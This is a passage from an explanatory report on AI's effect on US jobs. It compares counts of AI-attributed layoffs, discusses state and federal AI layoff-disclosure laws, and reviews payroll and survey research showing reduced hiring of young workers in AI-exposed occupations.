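Over roughly the same period, from March 2025 through March 2026, Challenger attributed 82,481 cuts to AI nationwide. That total counts jobs, most of them from a few huge announcements, while New York's zero counts companies.

Only a small share of the companies that cut jobs may do so because of AI. Challenger tracked roughly 350 to 450 job cut plans in each month for which it gave a number, which would come to about 3,600 over nine months. Duarte's 37 companies would be about 1% of those. If 1% of New York's filers had reason to tick the box and always did so, the chance of finding none among 160 would still be about 20%. If the true share were 5%, the chance would be less than one in 3,000.

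New York's result is strong evidence that very few companies will tell the state that technology contributed to their layoffs, but weaker evidence that they are hiding its role. Duarte's list leaves out small employers, though, and New York's question is broader, so the share of companies with a reason to tick the box is probably above 1%.

Some employers could leave the box empty in good faith. A company that cuts jobs to pay for data centers, or because it expects AI to do the work in two years, might reasonably decide that automation had not contributed. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs the company Guardian HR, blames a lack of guidance about what counts and whether employers must answer. Until that changes, he told Newsweek, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

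### A survey of bankers

Goldman Sachs also asked 100 of its investment bankers how their clients use AI. The bankers said that 11% of their clients were actively cutting jobs because of AI in the autumn of 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs*).

Bankers may hear about plans that a company would not put in a press release or on a state form. But their accounts are secondhand, and their clients are not typical American employers. The sample is also small. If each banker had described one client, the margin of error would be about plus or minus six percentage points.

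The survey also doesn't give the number of jobs cut, so a company that dismissed ten people would count as much as one that dismissed 10,000. Joseph Briggs told Axios there was a "clear skew" toward using AI for productivity and revenue instead of cutting costs (*AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)*, 2025). The survey predates the large rise in AI-attributed cuts in the spring of 2026, so the share may have changed since.

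| Count | Who reports | What qualifies | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Its staff, from announcements and other reports | AI is the reason assigned to the cut | May 2023 to October 2026 | 193,226 cuts |
| Goldman Sachs | Its economists, from announced layoffs | The company named AI as the reason | May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 layoffs |
| Duarte | The author, from disclosures, calls and news | AI or automation was a driver | January to about September 2026 | 172,871 people worldwide |
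| New York WARN notices | Employers | Technology or automation contributed | A little over a year from March 2025 | None of more than 160 companies |
| Goldman Sachs survey | 100 bankers, about their clients | The client is cutting jobs because of AI | Autumn 2025 | 11% of clients |

### Laws that would require more

New York changed its WARN form but not the state's WARN act. *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), a bill Senator Cooney introduced in January 2026, would add to the act a requirement that employers disclose AI or automation as a factor in workforce reductions.

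A second New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, goes much further. It would cover publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees that operate in the state. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) sets out what they would report each year:

- how many employees AI displaced, and how many hours of work it removed
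- how many jobs and hours it added
- how many positions the business eliminated by not refilling them because of AI
- why the business uses AI, and how people oversee it

The third item would cover a large gap in Challenger's count, which misses jobs that disappear when someone leaves. The state would publish the results by industry, region and business size. Both houses passed the bill in June 2026, according to the Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its supporters were still urging Hochul to sign it in early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

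Connecticut and California have already passed their own laws. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026 and adds AI and other technological changes to its layoff notices. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 951 on September 30. According to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, by the employment law firm Littler, the bill requires additional disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. It does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties.

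Starting in July 2027, California's law will require the state's employment department to publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement. This could become a much bigger test than New York's law because California employers announced 137,050 job cuts from January to November 2026, a fifth of the national total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs related to AI, and the figures would go into a public report. Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026. Jacobs said the data would also cover changes in hiring, retraining and the risk of displacement.

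The proposal was still a bill on December 3, when Giella wrote about it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Would employers report accurately?

When Hochul announced the plan for New York's checkbox, Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that employers might be reluctant to admit that they had cut jobs because of AI. The result so far is consistent with that warning but doesn't prove it.

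Honest employers would also have trouble counting AI layoffs. If a company cuts 250 jobs, only some of them because of AI, the AI Labor Information Act would let it report just those, whereas Challenger would probably count all 250 or none. But someone at the company has to estimate the number, and two managers could easily disagree. Putting the estimate on an official form doesn't make it more accurate, and a department could end up publishing guesses as government statistics.

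Goldfarb wants a national standard that requires a person to make the final decision on any firing and document the reason. A regulator could then at least check records made at the time of the decision.

In the Challenger, Gray & Christmas report on July's job cuts, Andy Challenger warned that regulation would make companies "even more careful" in what they announce. There was little sign of this after New York added its question. More than a year later, in May 2026, employers nationwide cited AI for a record number of cuts.

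California's law might have more effect. If a company tells investors that AI has made 3,000 jobs unnecessary but leaves AI out of its notice to the state, a union or a lawyer could use the contradiction against it. The company could avoid this by mentioning AI in both places or in neither. If many companies stop mentioning AI, Challenger's AI total could fall in the second half of 2027 for that reason alone.

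One check would be whether AI citations fell more in California than in states without such a law. Challenger publishes cuts by state and by reason, but not by the two combined, so outsiders would need a new table from the firm.

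## What employment data and research show

Challenger can count only the job cuts that employers announce, and it relies on the employers for the reasons. The government's job turnover survey, JOLTS, estimates layoffs and hiring across the whole economy but doesn't report how many layoffs are due to AI. Economists have used payroll and tax records to check whether people whose work AI can do are losing jobs. Most have found no broad loss of jobs so far. The clearest warning sign is that employment has fallen among American workers in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall seems to come mainly from slower hiring, which a count of job cuts would miss.

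### March 2026 in the official figures

US employers laid off or discharged 1,867,000 people in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Challenger's 15,341 AI-attributed cuts equal 0.8% of that total, and all 60,620 announced cuts equal 3.2%, or about one day of layoffs and discharges at March's average rate.

These percentages only compare the sizes of the two figures, because many of the 15,341 AI-attributed cuts are not among the 1,867,000 layoffs. The AI total probably includes 11,000 positions that Dell had eliminated by the end of January, some of them abroad. Without those, the AI-attributed cuts equal 0.2% of March layoffs. The percentage would be higher if the comparison covered only layoffs that employers make to shrink their workforce, because JOLTS layoffs also include firings and the end of seasonal jobs.

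| Measure | March 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced job cuts | 275,240 | 60,620 | −78% |
| AI-attributed cuts | 0 | 15,341 | n/a |
| JOLTS layoffs | 1,595,000 | 1,867,000 | +17% |
| Hires | 5,333,000 | 5,554,000 | +4% |
| Quits | 3,456,000 | 3,171,000 | −8% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.2% | 4.3% | +0.1 points |

Over the year, announced cuts fell by 78% while actual layoffs rose by 17%. Most of the contrast comes from the federal government. Challenger counted 216,915 government cuts in March 2025, but JOLTS shows only 8,000 federal layoffs that month. The other workers presumably left later, left in ways that JOLTS doesn't record as layoffs, or kept their jobs.

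Employers added a net 178,000 jobs in March, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). After revisions, employment rose by 160,000 in January and fell by 133,000 in February, according to Fox Business' *US economy added 178,000 jobs in March, well above expectations* (2026). The average net gain for the quarter was about 68,000 jobs a month.

The 15,341 cuts equal about 9% of the March payroll gain. That gain is the small difference between 5.6 million hires and 5.4 million departures, so almost any group of layoffs looks large beside it. If all 15,341 people had become unemployed at once, the national unemployment rate would have risen by about 0.01 percentage points.

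New claims for unemployment benefits are another measure of layoffs. At the late November 2025 pace of about 215,000 a week, people would file about 950,000 claims in a 31-day month. Another 15,341 claims would raise that total by 1.6%.

AI-attributed cuts peaked at 38,579 in May, about 2% of that month's layoffs. They fell 64% in June, but layoffs stayed at 1.8 million, according to the June edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Employers hired 5.3 million people that month. By November the unemployment rate had fallen to 4%, although payrolls shrank by 6,000.

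### Fewer hires instead of more layoffs

A company can shrink without dismissing anyone. Suppose a bank has 1,000 people in its back office. In a normal year 200 of them quit, retire or move to other departments, and the bank hires 200 replacements. If AI lets it manage with 100 replacements, the back office will have 900 people a year later. Challenger would have no announcement to count, and JOLTS would show no extra layoffs.

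A small drop in hiring can affect more people than the announced cuts. A 0.3% drop from March's 5,554,000 hires would have removed about as many jobs as the 15,341 cuts attributed to AI, and a 1% drop would have removed about 55,500. Slower hiring also hurts different people than layoffs do. The bank's experienced staff keep their jobs, while recent graduates who would have joined have to look elsewhere.

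If AI is reducing employment this way, hiring should fall in work that AI can do relative to other work, while layoffs stay about the same. JOLTS doesn't sort workers by occupation, but its figures for three industries with many office workers give a rough idea.

| Industry | Layoffs, March 2025 | Layoffs, March 2026 | Hires, March 2025 | Hires, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 37,000 | 27,000 | 170,000 | 130,000 |
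| Information | 36,000 | 66,000 | 77,000 | 95,000 |
| Professional and business services | 377,000 | 527,000 | 1,066,000 | 1,069,000 |

Finance and insurance companies fit the pattern, hiring 24% fewer people than a year earlier and laying off fewer too. The information industry, which includes software publishers, telecommunications and the media, does not fit because its layoffs and hiring both rose. Its layoffs had climbed every month since December, when they were 42,000, so the increase was probably more than a one-month fluke. Layoffs also rose in professional and business services, but that industry includes temporary staffing agencies, cleaners and security guards as well as consultants and programmers. The estimates for single industries come from small samples, so none of these changes is strong evidence about AI.

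Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs site, described the March market as still "low-hire/low-fire", though with slightly more movement than before. Employers added fewer than 10,000 jobs a month in 2025, the weakest pace outside a recession since 2002, according to 2 News (2026). The outlet attributed the weak hiring to high interest rates, uncertainty about President Trump's policies and, potentially, AI.

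*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate of how many white-collar jobs may be missing, made by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present and found that actual white-collar employment, at about 31.9 million, was 1.5 million below it. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers wrote, because employers never hired them.

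If AI caused only a seventh of that shortfall, that would equal all the job cuts Challenger has attributed to AI since 2023. But the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may also have contributed. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its earlier pace, which nobody can check.

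### The mix of occupations

Martha Gimbel's Budget Lab at Yale has looked for AI's effects in the share of workers who do each kind of job. If AI were replacing office clerks on a large scale, for example, clerks would make up a shrinking share of the workforce. The lab uses the government's monthly household survey, which reflects the combined effects of hiring, layoffs and career changes.

The lab's first study found broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The lab also compares occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do or assist with. Its update of October 14, 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes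 in the mix of occupations also had not clearly followed AI's arrival at work.

Exposed and unexposed occupations differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, which may distort comparisons between them. Lawyers and roofers, for instance, would have had different job markets even without AI. Gimbel and two colleagues accounted for such differences in a 2026 follow-up and still found no effect on total employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, similarly told Human Resources Director that mass replacement of workers by AI was not visible in labor data.

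These findings are good evidence against large, economy-wide job losses but weaker evidence about small groups. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford lab's payroll sample. A little over half of them, or about 4% of all workers, were in highly exposed occupations. Even if a fifth of those jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by less than 1%, and by less still if some of those workers found other jobs. The household survey could easily miss a change of that size.

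### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied young workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, using ratings from the AI model GPT-4, and divided the occupations into five exposure groups.

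From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both had started at 100, they would have ended at 89 and 110. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace:

1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 0.19

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

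The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers. For people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The study's results for the overall job market are therefore consistent with the Budget Lab's, although people often cite the two studies on opposite sides of the debate.

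The payroll records also support the hiring explanation. Since 2022, hiring and departures have slowed for all age groups. Among young workers, the slowdown in departures was no smaller in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, whereas mass dismissals would have pushed departures up there. The gap in hiring opened after 2022. Departures include quits, though, so a larger fall in quits could hide a small rise in layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed college-educated workers in California.

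*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) uses government surveys and reaches a similar conclusion about hiring. Since language models came into use, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for other groups. These workers' tasks within the same job have also been changing more.

How people use AI also seems to matter. The AI company Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people bring to its model Claude, including whether they hand over a whole task (automation) or work on it with the model (collaboration). Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these patterns with employment. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10% lower in occupations with automation scores one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations. This association was weaker for older workers.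 Collaborative use had no significant association with young workers' employment and a small positive association with employment among workers over 40.

This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason for a general hiring slump to follow how people use Claude. But the data come mostly from one company's customers, who may use AI differently from workers in general.

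A bigger concern is whether the payroll sample represents the country, since it has too many large firms and too many people in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a gap of 5.5 points to a gap of 1.1 points in the opposite direction, so its results are consistent with no gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised population weights in the government survey.

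Nobody knows yet whether the national gap also widened after 2024, so the 19% figure is best read as a finding about the sampled firms, not a national estimate.

### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet, which found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI. The study also found that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so AI chatbots can't have caused it. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

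Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When they compared occupations with similar sensitivity, the gap hardly changed. Their sensitivity measure uses rate changes before 2020 and works best for industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs. But the gap kept growing long after rates peaked, which higher rates alone don't easily explain.

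The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms in the sample since 2018. It shows how the gap changes after adjusting for other characteristics of the occupations. The ranges are approximate 95% margins of error, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Characteristics taken into account | Gap in employment growth, in points | Approximate range |
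|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work in job postings | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with college degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education makes by far the largest difference. It cuts the gap roughly in half, and the remainder could be due to chance. One explanation is that the job market for graduates got worse for reasons unrelated to AI, for instance because students learned less during the pandemic. Another is that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so education is part of how AI affects jobs. In that case, adjusting for education would hide some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

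Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have college degrees, young people's employment still fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed. Problems with college education can't easily explain that difference.

Pandemic overhiring could also explain the decline, an objection familiar from Block and other technology companies. The researchers tested this by excluding technology firms and, separately, computer occupations, and got similar results. They also tracked exposed occupations back to 2018. Young people's employment in these occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, then returned to its old level by November 2022. It has since fallen about 17 points below that level. If companies were only correcting pandemic hiring, the decline should have stopped near the old level, unless they cut too far or exposed occupations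 were already declining for another reason.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Experienced people can work from home fairly easily, but beginners need more help, so companies that went remote may have less reason to hire them. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings instead of payroll records. Office jobs often rank high on both AI exposure and suitability for remote work, so separating the two effects may require better data.

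Results could also depend on how researchers rate exposure. An occupation may be rated highly exposed because AI could help with many of its tasks, even if nobody uses it for them. The rating also doesn't show whether cheaper work would bring in more customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other ratings, and with each one, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%. But Brookings reports that Eckhardt and Goldschlag also tried several ratings, on household survey data, and generally found that unemployment had risen less for exposed workers. The ratings therefore probably aren't the main reason the studies disagree. The studies also cover different people and measure different outcomes.

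Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they say they can't tell how much of it comes from AI.

### New graduates

New college graduates should feel a hiring slowdown early, since almost all of them need a new job. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by how exposed their majors are to AI. Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed graduates, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries.

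*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used household survey data to show that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Fairlie and Wu thought this summer was the most likely to show an effect because AI use at work had become so common. Recent graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added almost two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

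Both findings can be true. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop has lower earnings but isn't unemployed. The Census paper also singles out the most exposed majors. If those majors made up a fifth of all graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the overall rate by only one point, which a household survey could miss.

Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work is available. That gives some support to Lambert and Schindler's explanation.

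Job advertisements provide some evidence of employers' own behavior. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI use is widespread, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the broader economy, it was almost unchanged. The timing and direction fit the payroll data, although postings don't measure actual hiring.

### Firms that adopt AI

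An occupation's exposure to AI measures only how much of its work AI could do. If AI is reducing employment, the effect should be strongest at companies that have started using it, though their competitors could also lose some jobs.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in Denmark in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, customer support specialists and teachers. In late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations, then compared changes for workers and workplaces that used chatbots with changes for similar ones that did not.

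"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", a study of Danish workers, found that average effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero two years after ChatGPT came out, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of workers who used chatbots every day. Workers who adopted chatbots were more likely to have changed occupations, often for better-paid ones, but too few switched to affect the average.

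The Danish data also show falling employment of early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the fall. Compared with other workplaces, they had no unusual change in total employment, in whom they hired or in who left, including among early-career staff. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that AI is reducing hiring, at least in Denmark up to the end of 2024.

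At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided their own and trained staff, 93% of workers had tried them and 28% used them daily, but only 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Across the survey, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. An employer can't cut many jobs if each worker saves only a little time and has other work to do. In RFBerlin's research summary *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum warns that headline job and wage figures will miss changes already happening inside workplaces.

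The study's main limitation is its date. By the end of 2024, Challenger had attributed about 17,000 US job cuts to AI, or 8% of the AI-attributed total by November 2026. AI has become much more capable since then, and many companies have moved from chatbots to agents that can complete longer tasks. Results from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of adoption in 2026.

In American research using résumés and job postings, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and employers were removing tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior staff.

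The studies may disagree partly because they identify adopters differently. The American study treats a firm as an adopter if its job postings ask for generative AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures everyday use of chatbots, since a company doesn't need specialists to let its staff use them. But a company that hires specialists may be rebuilding its processes around AI, with larger effects on jobs. Both studies could therefore be right about different kinds of adoption.

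Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can misstate AI's effect on jobs. A company may adopt AI because it is already trying to cut costs, in which case its junior hiring might have fallen anyway. AI can also affect firms that don't use it. If clients start using a chatbot to draft simple contracts, a small law firm that has never adopted AI could lose work and stop hiring. The comparison would count that loss among the firms assumed to be unaffected by AI.

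Studies of whole industries have also had different results. Johnston and Makridis found that AI exposure was associated with higher employment in US data through 2024. Tucker found less hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries right after ChatGPT came out, though the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says some of that decline may have begun earlier. Total employment and early-career hiring can move in opposite directions, for example if AI makes experienced workers more productive and their firms win more business.

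Researchers also disagree about pay. If employers needed less of a kind of work, they could pay less for it instead of hiring fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed workers. But *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, estimated a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations with heavy AI use. The decline was largest for the lowest earners and absent for the highest. The paper found no detectable effect on employment.

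The two studies use different data, and the ADP figures leave out bonuses, overtime and tips. They might therefore miss some of the wage effect on low-paid service workers, since tips and overtime matter for many of them. But low-paid service work is not an obvious first use for language models, so something else may have held back these workers' wages.

### Jobs that AI investment adds

Spending on AI also creates jobs. The Goldman Sachs economists who counted 208,000 announced AI layoffs estimate that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, Lichtenberg reported in Fortune. The money that one company saves on salaries may pay for this construction.

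The 319,000 figure compares current employment with a trend, while the 208,000 figure is a running total of layoffs announced since May 2023, and many of those workers have presumably found other jobs. The difference of 111,000 is therefore not the number of jobs AI has added. Neither figure includes people whom companies never hired because of AI. The construction estimate also depends on the trend Goldman chose, just as the estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs depends on the growth path of 2005 to 2019.

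The new jobs may not help the people who lost the old ones. A laid-off programmer in California can't easily become an electrician in Texas. A data center also needs far fewer people to run it than to build it, so the construction jobs will last only as long as companies keep building at the current pace.

Employers' announced hiring plans were 36% higher in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and announced job cuts were 41% lower, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. When Andy Challenger commented on November's rise in cuts, he mentioned the higher hiring plans and said that employers had announced "far fewer cuts this year than last".

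But the total covers all industries and includes seasonal jobs, so the increase may have little to do with AI. As in technology, announced hiring plans also do not reliably predict how many people employers hire. Payrolls fell slightly in November, after most of those plans had been announced.
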